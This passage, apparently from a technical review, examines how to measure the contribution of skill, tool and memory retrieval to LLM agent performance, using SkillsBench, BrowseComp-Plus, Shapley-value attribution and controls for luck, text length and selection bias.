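The retriever accounts for only part of the 79-point gap for GPT-4.1. In the ordinary condition, the model had to write its own queries and saw only the first 512 tokens of each of the five documents a search returned. When it used a better retriever, adding a tool for reading whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.42% to 43.61%. An oracle condition that also removes the need to write queries and shows more of each document will exaggerate how much a better retriever could help.

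### From gold skills to no skills in six conditions

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, by Liu and colleagues, compares conditions that range in small steps from an oracle condition to no skills. They used 84 SkillsBench tasks and a library of 34,198 public skills, and ran each task three times in each condition. The table gives the pass rates in percent. The paper reports Kimi's pass rate with distractors only in a chart.

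| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Gold skills, free choice | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Gold skills and distractors, free choice | 43.5 | – | 33.7 |
| Retrieved skills, gold skills in the library | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Retrieved skills, gold skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
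| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's pass rate fell by 20 points from the top condition to the bottom one. Claude lost the first 4.2 points when it could choose which skills to open, and in that condition it opened all the gold skills in only 49% of runs.

Adding distractors, up to a total of five skills, lowered performance by another 7.7 points. The main reason is probably that the share of runs in which Claude opened every gold skill fell to 31%, although distractors can also do harm when the agent opens them.

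In the next condition, Claude searches the library itself and keeps five skills. The number of skills hasn't changed, so the main difference is that some gold skills are now missing. Performance drops by 3.4 points. Removing the gold skills from the library, so that every search faces a library gap, lowers it by only 1.7 more.

The last 3.0 points of the fall are the difference between having general skills and having none. This difference may be due to chance, because Claude opened a skill in only 16.3% of the runs with general skills, and three points is about eight runs out of 252. If all runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between any two conditions would be about nine points either way. The size of each step is therefore uncertain, although the overall fall is clear.

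Taken at face value, the two steps that concern what Claude opens account for 60% of the fall, and imperfect retrieval accounts for 17%.

### Where Kimi and Qwen break the pattern

Liu and colleagues describe a consistent decline as conditions become more realistic, but the three models lose points at different steps. Kimi did as well when it could choose which skills to load as when it was forced to load them. It lost 13.7 points when the gold skills were removed from the library, while Claude lost only 1.7. Qwen lost 9.6 points as soon as it could choose, then gained 2.1 when distractors were added. With the gold skills removed, Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points below their own results with no skills.

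The models also differ in how often they open skills. The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened at least one.

| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold skills, free choice | 62.2 | 86.1 | 73.8 |
| Retrieved skills, gold skills in the library | 44.4 | 69.7 | 65.5 |
| Retrieved skills, gold skills removed | 16.3 | 37.7 | 54.8 |

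Claude usually didn't open the general skills, while Qwen opened at least one in more than half of its runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills. The opening rates are consistent with that conclusion, but drops of 2.0 and 0.8 points are too small to show that the general skills did harm.

The cause may be the harness or the retrieved skills rather than the model. Each model ran in a different harness (Claude Code, Terminus-2 or Qwen-Code) and did its own searching, so all three differ between columns. Liu and colleagues suspect that the harness explains Kimi's high opening rate.

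In a further experiment, the agent attempted the task with the same retrieved skills and without seeing the verifier, then judged which skills had helped and rewrote them for a second attempt. With the gold skills in the library, Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%, and the share of runs in which it opened skills rose from 44.4% to 72.2%. The gain in pass rate was more than twice the loss from imperfect retrieval, although some of it may come from the practice attempt. Kimi's pass rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% under the same conditions. When the gold skills were removed from the library, rewriting did not improve Claude's pass rate (38.4% before, 37.9% after).

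### Why the order matters

Imperfect retrieval lowered Claude's pass rate by only 3.4 points, partly because Claude was already ignoring many of the gold skills it had by that step in the sequence. Losing a skill that the agent would not have opened does not affect the result. With five skills on offer and free choice, Claude passed 43.5% of runs when every gold skill was there and 38.4% when none was, so retrieval could account for at most 5.1 points in that setting. A missing gold skill would probably lower the pass rate more if Claude had to load everything it retrieved, but the study did not test this.

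An example with all four combinations makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a developer can improve the retriever, the executor or both, with these pass rates:

| | Old executor | Better executor |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 20% | 25% |
| Better retriever | 30% | 60% |

Improving the retriever first adds 10 points (from 20% to 30%), but improving it after the executor adds 35 (from 25% to 60%). Similarly, improving the executor adds 5 points if done first and 30 if done second. Crediting each part with what it adds alone accounts for only 15 of the 40 points gained, while crediting each with what the system loses without it gives 65. The first method leaves out the 25 points that appear only when both parts improve, and the second counts them twice. Such a joint gain could happen if, for instance, the old executor rarely opens the skills that the better retriever finds.

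The second kind of overcounting occurs in *SkillCorpus*, where Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) filtered about 821,000 public skill files down to 96,401 and trained a retriever on the result. With the model Qwen3.5-397B in a harness called Raven, the filtered library and trained retriever together raised the SkillsBench pass rate from 9.2% to 22.6%, a gain of 13.4 points. Going back to an untrained retriever lowered the pass rate by 8.8 points, and going back to the unfiltered library lowered it by 7.7. These losses add up to 16.5 points, more than the whole gain.

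### Averaging over the orders

One way to get shares that add up is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It takes every order in which the parts could be improved, notes what each part adds when its turn comes, and averages. For *n* parts, with *v*(*S*) the pass rate when the parts in set *S* are improved and *N* the set of all parts, part *i* receives

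φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* ⊆ *N* that doesn't contain *i*. With two parts there are only two orders, so in the example

φ(retriever) = (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points,

φ(executor) = (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points.

These add up to the full 40. The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total gain. Parts that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a part that never changes the result must get nothing. If researchers average the results of two benchmarks, each part's share must be the average of its shares on the two.

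The method weights every order of replacement equally, so it splits the 25 joint points evenly between the retriever and the executor. A developer who already has the better executor should expect 35 points from the new retriever, and the average of 22.5 isn't the gain in any choice a developer actually faces. The shares also depend on the starting system. If the old retriever were worse, the same new one would usually be credited with more points.

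Computing the shares also requires testing every combination. Wang and colleagues did not run the untrained retriever on the unfiltered library, so they can't compute either share. They can still compute the difference between the shares, because the missing result cancels out. It equals the difference between the two mixed conditions, 14.9% − 13.8% = 1.1 percentage points in the retriever's favour. Each of those conditions had one run per task, so the difference is one task out of 87.

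Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied the method to agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, running all four modules. They then tested all 16 ways of dividing the modules between it and a stronger model, and repeated this for nine models and several kinds of task.

The shares varied greatly between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate on operating-system tasks by 59.8 points, of which reasoning accounted for 45.8 and action for 7.1. On formal proofs it raised the rate by 79.8 points, of which action accounted for 66.0 and reasoning for 5.7. A module's effect also depended on the order in which the modules were replaced. In algebra, using Claude for only the planning module lowered success from 21.6% to 18.4%, but planning's average share across all the mathematics tasks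 was a positive 3.8 points.

When Yang and colleagues started from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama on the robot tasks, the shares changed. The ranking of the tested models was more stable. For reasoning, 91.67% of the pairs of models kept their order, but for reflection only 58.33% did, not far above the 50% expected by chance. None of the four modules is a retriever, so the study does not measure how much retrieval contributes.

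Some orders of adding parts make no sense for skills. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among the parts of a single skill, such as its rules, examples and scripts. Deleting a script but keeping the instruction to run it would measure how the agent copes with a broken document. The paper therefore uses only orders in which each part is added after the parts it depends on.

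Deleting text also shortens what the model has to read. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Li and colleagues test each part twice, once by deleting it and once by replacing it with neutral filler of equal length. If a part adds 6 points compared with filler but only 2 compared with a shorter document, its content adds 6 points and its length takes away 4, so the document's author should shorten it rather than delete it. This assumes that the filler has no effect beyond its length. Swapping the retriever also mixes the effects of content and length whenever the new bundles are longer than the old ones.

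The number of test runs grows quickly. For a skill with 50 parts, 40 tasks and only ten sampled orders, a straightforward version would need 40,800 runs. Li and colleagues test each order on a small set of tasks and stop when the score matches that of the full skill. By their formula, this reduces the total to about 1,900 runs.

### Changing the retriever over a fixed collection

BrowseComp-Plus provides a real version of the two-by-two table, because every agent searches the same documents. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a retriever that searches by meaning.

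| | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% |

The better retriever adds 20.8 points with GPT-4.1 and 14.2 with GPT-5, an average of 17.5. The better model adds 41.3 points with BM25 and 34.7 with the better retriever, an average of 38.0. The retriever adds less when the model is better, the reverse of the invented example. With BM25, GPT-5 ran about 23 searches per question and GPT-4.1 about ten, so GPT-5 had more chances to make up for poor results.

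Much of the model's 38-point advantage comes from better searching, not just better use of what it found. With BM25, GPT-4.1 retrieved 16.42% of the evidence documents over the course of its searches, while GPT-5 retrieved 61.70% from the same index. Qwen3-32B scored only ten points below GPT-4.1 in the oracle condition, but with the better retriever it made fewer than one search per question and answered 10.36% of questions correctly. Its low recall looks like a retrieval failure, although the agent hardly used the retriever.

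The same thing happened in the study by Liu and colleagues. A single search by meaning placed 47.0% of the gold skills in the top five results. The figure was 65.5% when Claude wrote and revised its own queries and could combine keyword search with search by meaning. With only a keyword tool, it was 26.6%.

Agents take part in the search, so a clean swap of the retriever has to keep their search tools the same. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) examines whether keyword search is enough for more capable models, using BrowseComp-Plus. Its agents have separate tools for searching, reading the results and reading a document, while most of the earlier systems it compares them with have a single tool that returns five results. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the tools as easily as from the retriever. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) uses no index.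 Its agent searches the documents with ordinary terminal commands, so retrieval and execution are not separate parts that researchers could swap.

### Two more results in favour of retrieval

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* uses ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark that provides an official set of about ten tools for each task. Replacing this oracle set with tools from a standard retriever lowered GPT-3.5's pass rate by 11.4 points, to 50.6%, on one part of the benchmark. Training retrievers on tool data recovered part of the loss.

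GPT-3.5 failed 38% of these tasks even with the official tools, more than three times as many as better retrieval could prevent. The paper concludes from the same figures that retrieval is crucial. By the paper's description, a pass also requires the agent to call the labelled tools, so a retriever that found equally good substitutes may have received no credit. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about current agents.

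Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, compared retrieval with the way an agent stores its memories. Using 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, they combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. GPT-5-mini answered from the top five results. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| How the memories were written | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Both, re-ranked by a model |
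|---|---|---|---|
| Raw excerpts | 59.2 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 49.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Summaries of sessions | 62.7 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Average | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.2 |

The averages for the search methods differ by 20 points. Yuan and colleagues report that, for any one search method, changing the way of writing makes a difference of only 3 to 8 points, and they conclude that retrieval is the dominant factor. Their table doesn't quite support the 3-to-8 range, because the spread between ways of writing is 7.8 points for two of the search methods but 13.3 for keyword search.

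The conclusion also depends on including keyword search, which did badly. The averages for the other two methods differ by 3.8 points, less than the 7.8 points between ways of writing. A component's measured effect depends on which versions of it the researchers compare, so a weak alternative can make any component look dominant.

Yuan and colleagues also had a model sort the wrong answers by type of failure. Retrieval failures ranged from 11.4% to 46.3% of all questions, while failures to use a relevant memory stayed between 3.9% and 8.1%. However, the retrieval failures include details that the system never stored, which are library gaps. A wrong answer also counts as a failure of use if the agent received even one relevant memory, although it may have needed several. The study used one answering model throughout, so it can't show how much a better executor would add.

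### Nearly nothing left for retrieval to gain

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Skill2Query*. Their system splits each skill file into capabilities, parameters and examples, then writes imitation user requests for each capability. It adds these requests to the search index or uses them to train a retriever. They tested the effect on 747 problems from TheoremQA, a set of questions that each require a theorem. Each problem has one gold skill in the SRA-Bench library. The system put the full text of the top-ranked skill into the prompt, and the model answered in one step.

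| Model | No skill | Retrieved skill | Gold skill | Gap to gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.05% | 83.53% | 84.07% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 79.79% | 83.13% | 83.27% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.76% | 82.33% | 85.69% | 3.36 |

The gap is four problems for GPT-5.4 and one for Qwen. Even with a perfect retriever, GPT-5.4 would have 119 wrong answers, whether because of its reasoning, the skills or the official answers.

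Good retrieval only partly explains these small gaps. With plain keyword search, which ranked the gold skill first on just 60% of the problems, GPT-5.4 still scored 82.73%, 1.3 points below the oracle. The model could already solve most of the problems without a skill, so a wrong one seldom mattered. Ding and colleagues also ran this test on TheoremQA, the dataset where their retriever works best. After training, the retriever ranked the gold skill first for 85% of TheoremQA problems, compared with 22% on LogicBench, a set of logic problems.

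### Why the studies disagree

A simple model accounts for much of the disagreement. Let *c* be the share of tasks for which the retriever delivers what the agent needs, *q*₁ the pass rate with that material and *q*₀ the pass rate without it. The overall pass rate is *cq*₁ + (1 − *c*)*q*₀, and perfect retrieval would raise it to *q*₁. The gap to the oracle is therefore

(1 − *c*)(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

This calculation assumes that a wrong skill is no worse than none, and that tasks with hard-to-find material are no harder in other ways. For GPT-5.4 on TheoremQA, *c* is about 0.85 and *q*₁ − *q*₀ is 4.0 points, which gives a gap of 0.6 points, close to the observed 0.54. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 1.8 points, about half of the observed 3.36. Wrong skills may have misled DeepSeek more easily than GPT-5.4.

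Task length affects both factors. A one-step problem with one gold skill needs only one successful search, so *c* can be high. A BrowseComp-Plus question has 6.1 evidence documents on average, and an agent may need many searches to collect them, so retrieval has more chances to fail. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes after it has the material, which lowers *q*₁ and therefore the value of finding the material.

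The library matters because some material is much easier to do without. A model may remember a theorem, but it is unlikely to know the obscure facts needed for BrowseComp-Plus. The library also has to contain something useful. Wang and colleagues grouped SkillsBench tasks by how well the best retrieved skill matched the request. The average gain from skills rose from 2.2 points in the group with the poorest matches to 25.1 in the group with the best. The match score was essentially unrelated to the pass rate without skills, so easier tasks don't explain the trend. However, a low score can mean either that the library has no suitable skill or that the search missed it.

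How much a correctly delivered skill helps depends on the model and the harness. On TheoremQA, the gold skill raised DeepSeek's score by 11.9 points and those of the two stronger models by about 4 points each. The harness can matter just as much. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B identical preselected skills in two harnesses, it gained 13.4 points in Raven and 5.8 in OpenClaw. In the records they inspected, the agent in OpenClaw tended to write scripts and stop without running them, while in Raven it ran its work, checked it and fixed the errors. They offer this as a possible explanation based on those cases, not an established cause. If they are right, a better retriever would help more in Raven than in OpenClaw, even with the same model, library and tasks.

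## What a gain from better retrieval does and does not show

Papers on retrieval often report two improvements together: the new retriever finds more of the labelled skills or tools, and agents that use it pass more tasks. Zhang's review of how researchers evaluate skills and tools cites *Capability Pages*, a study that added notes on what each capability is not for. Recall rose with every retriever tested, and agents' average success rose by 3.62 percentage points. It is natural to conclude that the agents did better because they received more of what they needed. That conclusion needs four premises:

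1. The new retriever delivers more of the skills that the tasks need.
2. The agents' probability of success rose, so the higher score wasn't luck.
3. The new retriever caused the rise, because nothing else differed between the two sets of runs.
4. The rise came from agents using the additional skills, and not from some other difference in what they received.

Higher recall is evidence only that the retriever delivers more of the relevant skills, and it is imperfect evidence because the labels miss skills that could substitute for the labeled ones. Repeated runs can rule out luck, and changing only the retriever can show that it caused the gain. None of this shows that the additional skills were responsible, because the new bundle may also be longer or shorter, use a different format, or lead the agent to do more work. Zhang notes that *Capability Pages* presents its account of where the gain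 came from as only a sketch.

### Luck, length and format

Luck can easily produce a gain of a few points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents with 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. An unchanged agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, two evaluations of the same agent will differ by three points or more about one time in six. SkillsBench has only 87 tasks, so the score from a single attempt at it is even noisier.

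Extra text can also change results, regardless of its content. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with nine model configurations on 56 data-science tasks. The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with a model-written skill for that kind of task, and 66.9% with a skill of equal length about office supplies. These differences are small enough to be chance, so neither content nor length had a measurable effect. But the study did not include a skill already known to help, so we can't tell whether a good skill would have raised the pass rate on these tasks.

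A skill's format is harder to control. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares agents given no skill, the original SkillsBench skill, or one of four rewrites that range from general principles to step-by-step checklists. According to the paper, the rewrites may still differ in length, order and even meaning. A retriever that delivers summaries or selected sections raises the same problem, because it changes both which skills the agent receives and how they are presented.

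Graph-of-Skills avoids some of these problems, because its bundles had the same format and length limits as those from search by meaning. Extra computation is also unlikely to explain its lead, since it used about 11% more tokens than search by meaning with GPT-5.2 Codex and slightly fewer with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, Liu, Li and colleagues describe their main experiment as a comparison of whole systems. They say that connecting this experiment to their separate test of the graph would require comparing agents with identical prompts.

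### Beating a weaker retriever

With GPT-5.2 Codex, Graph-of-Skills scored 34.4 and search by meaning scored 21.5. That experiment had no arm without skills, so the gap doesn't show that retrieved skills helped. If the same agent would have scored 25 without skills, search by meaning lowered its score and Graph-of-Skills raised it. If it would have scored 36, both lowered it.

Retrieved skills sometimes lower scores. In *SkillCenter*, a paper on a library of 216,938 skills, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models three skills found by keyword search for programming and data tasks. On 1,979 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% without skills and 83% with them. With three irrelevant skills of similar length it passed 84%, so the extra text probably caused most of the drop. A new retriever could have raised the keyword-search score by two points and still left it below the score without skills.

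### Three measures of whether skills help

An agent's results on tasks where it didn't retrieve a skill are a misleading no-skill baseline for tasks where it did. Cho and Park (2026) show why in *Skill Following*. They gave 17 models short Python problems and a library of nine coding skills, such as binary search and checks for empty inputs. Each model attempted each problem twice, once without a search tool and once with a tool that let it search the library up to three times. Each search returned the full text of three skills.

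They calculated three measures:

- Retrieval lift uses only the runs with the search tool. It is the pass rate on tasks where the model retrieved a skill minus the pass rate on tasks where it did not.
- The overall skill-access effect is the pass rate with the search tool minus the pass rate without it, across all tasks.
- The retrieval-invoked actual-use effect, or actual-use effect for short, is that same difference, but only for tasks on which the model retrieved a skill when it could.

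On one set of 80 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a retrieval lift of +31.6 points and an actual-use effect of −9.1. It passed far more often on tasks where it retrieved skills than on tasks where it didn't, but it did better on the first group when run without the search tool. Retrieval lift compares different tasks, grouped by whether the model retrieved skills, so if the model retrieves mostly on easy problems, skills will appear to help even if they are useless.

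However, this example is weaker than it looks, because the lift compares the 77 of 80 problems on which DeepSeek retrieved skills with the three on which it didn't. The reported figures imply that it passed 50 of the 77 and one of the three. If it had passed one more of the three, the lift would have been −1.7 points. The actual-use effect is also uncertain, because it comes from three tasks gained and ten lost (p = 0.09).

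Other results show more clearly that retrieval lift can be wrong, and in either direction. On another set of 80 problems, DeepSeek gained one task and lost 19. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retrieved nothing on 44 of 240 problems, so its comparison is less lopsided, and its lift was positive and its actual-use effect negative on all three sets. Across those sets, the two measures had opposite signs in 14 of the 39 cases that Cho and Park could compare. On a second benchmark, the signs differed in 3 of 13 cases, but there the lift was negative and the actual-use effect positive.

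### Harm from the search tool itself

Poor skills could explain the losses, so Cho and Park changed what the search returned. The table gives the overall effect of skill access, in percentage points, compared with runs that had no search tool.

| What the search returned | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| The library's skills | −15.8 | −17.9 |
| Random, irrelevant skills | −15.4 | −17.9 |
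| Deliberately misleading skills | −9.6 | −17.5 |
| Filler text | −10.8 | −7.1 |
| Nothing | −10.0 | −15.4 |

The two models scored 10.0 and 15.4 points lower with a search tool that returned nothing, so most of the harm seems to come from having and using the tool. Small differences between the rows mean little, because the top row covers three sets of problems and the others cover three runs of a single set.

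In a more extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, received no skills on any of 240 mathematics problems, but its pass rate was 65.8 points lower with the search tool than without it. It presumably mishandled the tool or the format of its answers.

Cho and Park also had GPT-5.5 read 85 runs in which DeepSeek or Gemini retrieved a skill and then failed a task that the same model had passed without the search tool. In 58 of these runs, GPT-5.5 found no clear sign that the answer had used the skill. People checked 50 of the 85 runs, and in 84% of the cases they could compare, they agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether the model had used the skill.

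The drawbacks of the search tool matter most when researchers compare an agent that uses a retriever with one that has no skills, because the result combines the effect of the skills with the effect of the tool. When they swap one retriever for another behind the same tool, those drawbacks affect both conditions and should largely cancel out.

### Selection within the same task

Comparing results on the same tasks controls for task difficulty. Zhang objects that it doesn't control for differences between attempts at the same task. An agent may search in only some attempts, and those may be the ones that were already going well or badly.

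Let *Y*₁ be the result of a run with the search tool, *Y*₀ the result of the paired run without it, and *R* = 1 if the first run retrieved a skill. As before, μ₁(*x*) and μ₀(*x*) are the probabilities of passing task *x* with and without the tool. Zhang splits the actual-use effect into three parts:

E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | *R* = 1] = E[μ₁(*x*) − μ₀(*x*) | *R* = 1] + E[*Y*₁ − μ₁(*x*) | *R* = 1] − E[*Y*₀ − μ₀(*x*) | *R* = 1].

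The first part is the average effect of having the search tool, with more weight on tasks where the agent retrieves more often. The second is how much better the runs with retrieval did than a typical run of the same task with the tool. The third is how much better the paired runs without the tool did than a typical run of the same task without it. If the paired runs are independent, the third part is zero and does not offset the second.

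In Zhang's example, a fair coin toss decides whether an agent passes a task, with or without the search tool, so the tool has no effect. The agent happens to search only in runs that will pass. Each of these runs is paired with a run without the tool, decided by a separate toss. All the runs with retrieval pass but only half of their partners do, so the tool appears to add 50 percentage points. If one toss decided both runs in each pair, all the partners would pass too, and the apparent effect would be zero.

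The error can also make a tool look harmful. If the agent searched only in runs that were going to fail, the same useless tool would appear to lower performance by 50 points. This case is perhaps more realistic, since an agent in trouble has more reason to look for help.

Cho and Park used the same random seed for both runs in a pair, but the prompts differed because only one described the search tool. Nobody knows how closely the chance events in the two runs matched, so the size and direction of the error are unknown.

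The objection makes little difference to the DeepSeek result, however. DeepSeek retrieved skills on 233 of the 240 problems in the three sets, so the actual-use effect excludes only seven problems. That effect is −15.9 points, almost the same as the overall effect of −15.8, which involves no selection. The error could be much larger for a model that retrieves skills on only a third of its tasks.

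Cho and Park acknowledge similar limits. They say the actual-use effect is not an unbiased causal effect and doesn't measure a model's general ability to use skills. It applies only to the models, library and search method they tested, and their tasks were short problems rather than long agent runs. To separate the causes, they recommend adding arms with gold skills and arms with descriptions alone.

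### Randomising what the agent loads

To learn whether loading a skill helps, researchers have to decide at random whether the agent gets it. As in the test of a single failed run, they can save the run when the agent asks for a skill and continue several copies, some with the skill's text and some without. All the copies get the same skill descriptions and have the same number of steps left, but they can act differently from then on. The difference in pass rate is the effect of loading that skill at that point. Repeating this at many requests on many tasks would give an average effect.

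This effect can differ from the effect of having skills available. In another of Zhang's examples, the skill descriptions in the prompt improve performance on every task, but the full skills are useless. Agents with access to skills then do better, even in runs where they load one, although loading it contributes nothing.

Some studies already come close to this design. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) randomly includes or hides each skill in a library over many trials and compares the agent's average results with and without it. The agent's choices therefore don't determine which skills are available, but the randomisation happens before the run, not at the moment of need. Zhang considers *SkillApt* the closest to measuring the value of loading a skill. It compares matched runs with and without a skill to learn when loading is worthwhile. On problems from SRA-Bench, it loaded skills for 31.5%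 of tasks and was as accurate as a system that always loaded the top search result. But its decision to load a skill depends only on the task's wording, so its results don't cover needs that arise during a run, such as at step 40.

### Counting gained and lost tasks

An average gain can hide tasks that an agent used to pass and now fails. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) counted gains and losses separately on 486 office tasks. They tested three model-harness pairs with three skill libraries each, and compared each result with the same agent without skills. The skills turned 553 failures into passes and 324 passes into failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains.

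Luck alone could produce the 324 losses, because each task was run only once in each condition. The losses therefore don't show that skills harmed the agent. They make up 7.4% of all pairs. If the agents had an even chance of passing 30% of the tasks and always passed or always failed the rest, skills that had no effect would produce losses in a quarter of that 30%, or 7.5% of all pairs.

Tank and Nama's design can also count one piece of luck three times, because all three libraries share the same baseline run. If the agent passed a task without skills by luck, the task may count as a loss for each library. In 14 of the 81 losses on questions about financial documents, the agent had opened no skill, and Tank and Nama concluded that the skill descriptions alone had influenced it. One kind of evidence they accepted was that the same task changed in the same way with several libraries, but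 a lucky baseline run would also produce this pattern.

The surplus of gains over losses is better evidence than either count alone, because chance would tend to make the two equal. After correction for multiple comparisons, the surplus was significant in 3 of the 18 comparisons, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks.

Repeating each run a few times doesn't solve the problem if researchers then count the tasks with a lower score. Suppose again that the agent always has an even chance of passing, and that each arm has three runs per task. The two arms have equal numbers of passes with probability 20/64. Each arm is equally likely to score higher in the remaining 44/64, so the arm with skills looks worse on about 22/64 of the tasks, or 34%, although skills harmed none of them. Adding tasks only makes this wrong estimate more stable. Ten runs per task in each arm would raise the figure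 to 41%, because ties become rarer.

There are several remedies:

- Run the agent without skills twice and count how many tasks change. This shows how many changes occur when there is nothing to cause them.
- Calculate a confidence interval for the effect on each task, wide enough to allow for the number of tasks. Then report the share of tasks that are clearly worse and the share that might be.
- Fit a statistical model of how the effect varies between tasks, and state its assumptions.

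Zhang found no study in the review that reported either of the shares based on intervals. These shares require many runs. With three runs per arm, even if the agent always passed a task without skills and always failed it with them, the drop would not be significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.10 by Fisher's exact test).

### When the plain agent gets more steps

Skills and retrieval also use computation that the agent could use for the task itself. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* with three add-ons for web agents. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes reusable workflows from earlier tasks, Agent Skill Induction (ASI) turns them into short programs, and ReasoningBank records lessons from successes and failures. All three learn as the agent works through the benchmark, and this learning requires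 extra model calls.

Agents with an add-on could take up to ten steps per task. The plain agent could take up to 15, and a script removed duplicated text from the web pages it read. The table gives the average success rate over three runs of 655 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with the tokens used per task in brackets.

| Model | Plain agent, 15 steps | AWM | ASI | ReasoningBank |
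|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (74,000) | 39.3% (99,000) | 41.0% (107,000) | 39.3% (83,000) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90,000) | 27.0% (89,000) | 29.0% (100,000) | 24.6% (81,000) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (96,000) | 38.0% (115,000) | 40.2% (126,000) | 37.0% (102,000) |

The plain agent had the highest average with all three models and used the fewest tokens with two of them. It tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6% on a set of business-software tasks.

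Hajimiri and colleagues conclude that the gains from such add-ons often vanish when the plain agent has a similar budget. With Gemini, though, the add-ons produced no average gain to begin with. The plain agent's average across the four websites, with ten steps and no script, works out at 41.4%, slightly above all three add-ons. Raising the limit to 15 steps, still without the script, brought it to 45.4%.

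On two of the four websites, an add-on beat the plain agent when both had ten steps, but not when the plain agent had 15. On the administration site of an online shop, ASI scored 52.8% and the plain agent 48.7%, but the plain agent reached 57.1% with 15 steps. On a Reddit-like site, AWM scored 47.5% and the plain agent 45.3%, but the plain agent also reached 47.5% with 15 steps. On both sites, the plain agent with 15 steps used fewer tokens than the add-on. The 2.2-point lead on the Reddit-like site is small enough to be luck.

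*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) reported that its method, AWM, produced a gain of 12.0 points on WebArena. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models can already do much of what such add-ons were meant to provide. The two studies used different agents and baselines, so their results can't show how much of the difference between them is due to better models and how much to a larger budget.

The budgets were also only roughly equal. An agent decides how much to do, so Hajimiri and colleagues limited its steps instead of its tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used more tokens than two of the add-ons. The results don't apply directly to a library built in advance, because the work of building it can be spread over many later tasks.

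A comparison without equal budgets is still valid, but it measures a retriever's total effect, including the effect of any extra tokens used. Suppose a new retriever raises an agent's pass rate from 40% to 46% and uses 30% more tokens, and that spending those tokens on extra steps instead would raise it to 48%. A developer deciding whether to install the retriever as it stands needs to know the six-point gain. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know that the retriever does two points worse than the extra steps. To measure that difference exactly, researchers would have to set the same limit for every arm in advance and specify how each arm may divide it between searching and working.

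### The arms a study needs

Crediting a gain to retrieval takes at least five arms, all with the same model, harness and tasks.

| Arm | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No skills and no search tool | – | – |
| Irrelevant skills, equal in number, length and format | No skills | The effect of extra text and of the search tool |
| Old retriever | Irrelevant skills | Whether the content of its skills helps |
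| New retriever | Old retriever | The effect of changing the retriever |
| Gold skills | New retriever | Roughly the most that better retrieval could still add |

The agent should also perform better with the new retriever than with no skills, or there is no reason to install the retriever. The irrelevant skills should reach the agent through the same search tool as the real ones, so that the tool's own effect is the same in both arms.

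These arms still don't prove that the gain came from the gold skills that only the new retriever found. To test that, researchers can replace each of those skills in the new retriever's bundles with an irrelevant skill of the same length. If the pass rate falls back to the old retriever's level, the replaced skills account for the gain. If it barely changes, something else about the new bundles must be responsible. To support claims about efficiency, researchers also need an arm that gives the plain agent the same budget.

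When pass rates are near 50%, each arm needs about 1,570 independent runs, or 18 per SkillsBench task, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five percentage points. Comparing the arms task by task can reduce that number.

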